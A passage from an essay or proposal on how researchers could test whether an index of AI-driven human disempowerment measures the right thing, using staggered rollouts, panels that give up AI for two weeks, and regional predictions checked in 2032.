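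A method designed to find the people who are worst off is poorly suited to measuring a loss that everyone shares. So it seems better to publish measures of institutions, such as how far policy follows public opinion, alongside the personal index rather than in it.

### How an index could turn out to be wrong

An index can be internally consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers could test for this in at least three ways, and they should write down beforehand which results would count against the index.

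Researchers could begin with a staggered rollout. Suppose a government plans to give AI to 40 benefits offices in four waves and chooses the order at random. The researchers score claimants at every office before the first wave and again before the last. If the index rises from 0.20 to 0.30 at offices that have AI and from 0.20 to 0.24 at those still without it, AI probably accounts for 0.06 of the rise, and something that affected every office accounts for the other 0.04.

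To test the index, researchers also need independent evidence of what the AI did. Suppose auditors find that offices with AI correct 55% of their mistakes, down from 90%. An office at 55% still passes the town's cutoff of 50%, so the index wouldn't change. It would miss a serious loss because of its cutoff, so researchers should publish the correction rate itself.

Researchers can also use a rollout to test whether the index moves in the right direction. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of assistant behaviours that support human agency. Researchers could give half a group an assistant that encourages learning and the other half one that just gives answers. If later unaided tests showed a clear difference between the groups but the index did not, the index would be too crude to use.

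The second method is a panel study in which researchers score 1,000 people on the index, then ask a randomly chosen half to go without AI for two weeks. If the index works, the people in that half whom it counts as disempowered should struggle most. They might complete 40% fewer of their usual tasks, for example, while the others who gave up AI complete 10% fewer. A 25% drop in both groups would show that the index doesn't predict who is vulnerable.

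The people who rely on AI most are also the most likely to refuse a test that takes it away, and researchers shouldn't take AI away from someone who needs it to manage her medicines. Researchers would therefore have to report who did not take part, or the results would understate how much people depend on AI.

The same panel could test proposals for protecting skills. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a model to argue that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most human capability. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some panel members to work without AI one day in five for a year. Such a test is needed because the paper describes loss of ability as universal, which the colonoscopy studies, taken together, don't support.

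The last test is whether the index predicts a later loss of influence better than income does, and by enough to justify the effort of building it. Income tracks other disadvantages less closely than one might expect. In a study of nine European countries that Alkire cites, 19.6% of people were persistently poor in income or persistently short of material goods, but not both.

Researchers could score 60 regions in 2027 and return in 2032 to measure how closely policy in each one still follows public opinion. They would use half the regions to estimate how income and the index relate to that outcome, and the other half to test the predictions. If predictions from income alone are off by 10 percentage points on average, and adding the index reduces the error to 7, the index is probably worth compiling, but it isn't if the error only falls to 9.9. The outcome must not be one of the index's own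 indicators, or the index would partly be used to predict itself. Ravallion suggests that when an index has a clear purpose, a model of the outcomes it is meant to affect could also help set its weights, and researchers could use the first 30 regions to fit that model too.

This would also help show when effects on individuals add up to a loss of influence for institutions and society, which *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats as an open question. But five years may be too short, because the test will have little to predict if hardly any region loses influence by 2032.

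Publishing the index's scores might make its predictions harder to test. If a region gets a bad score in 2027 and its government prevents the predicted loss by restoring appeals and training staff to work without AI, the index will look wrong even though its warning was useful. Researchers could avoid this by keeping some regions' scores sealed until 2032, but they would then be withholding a warning from the people who live there.
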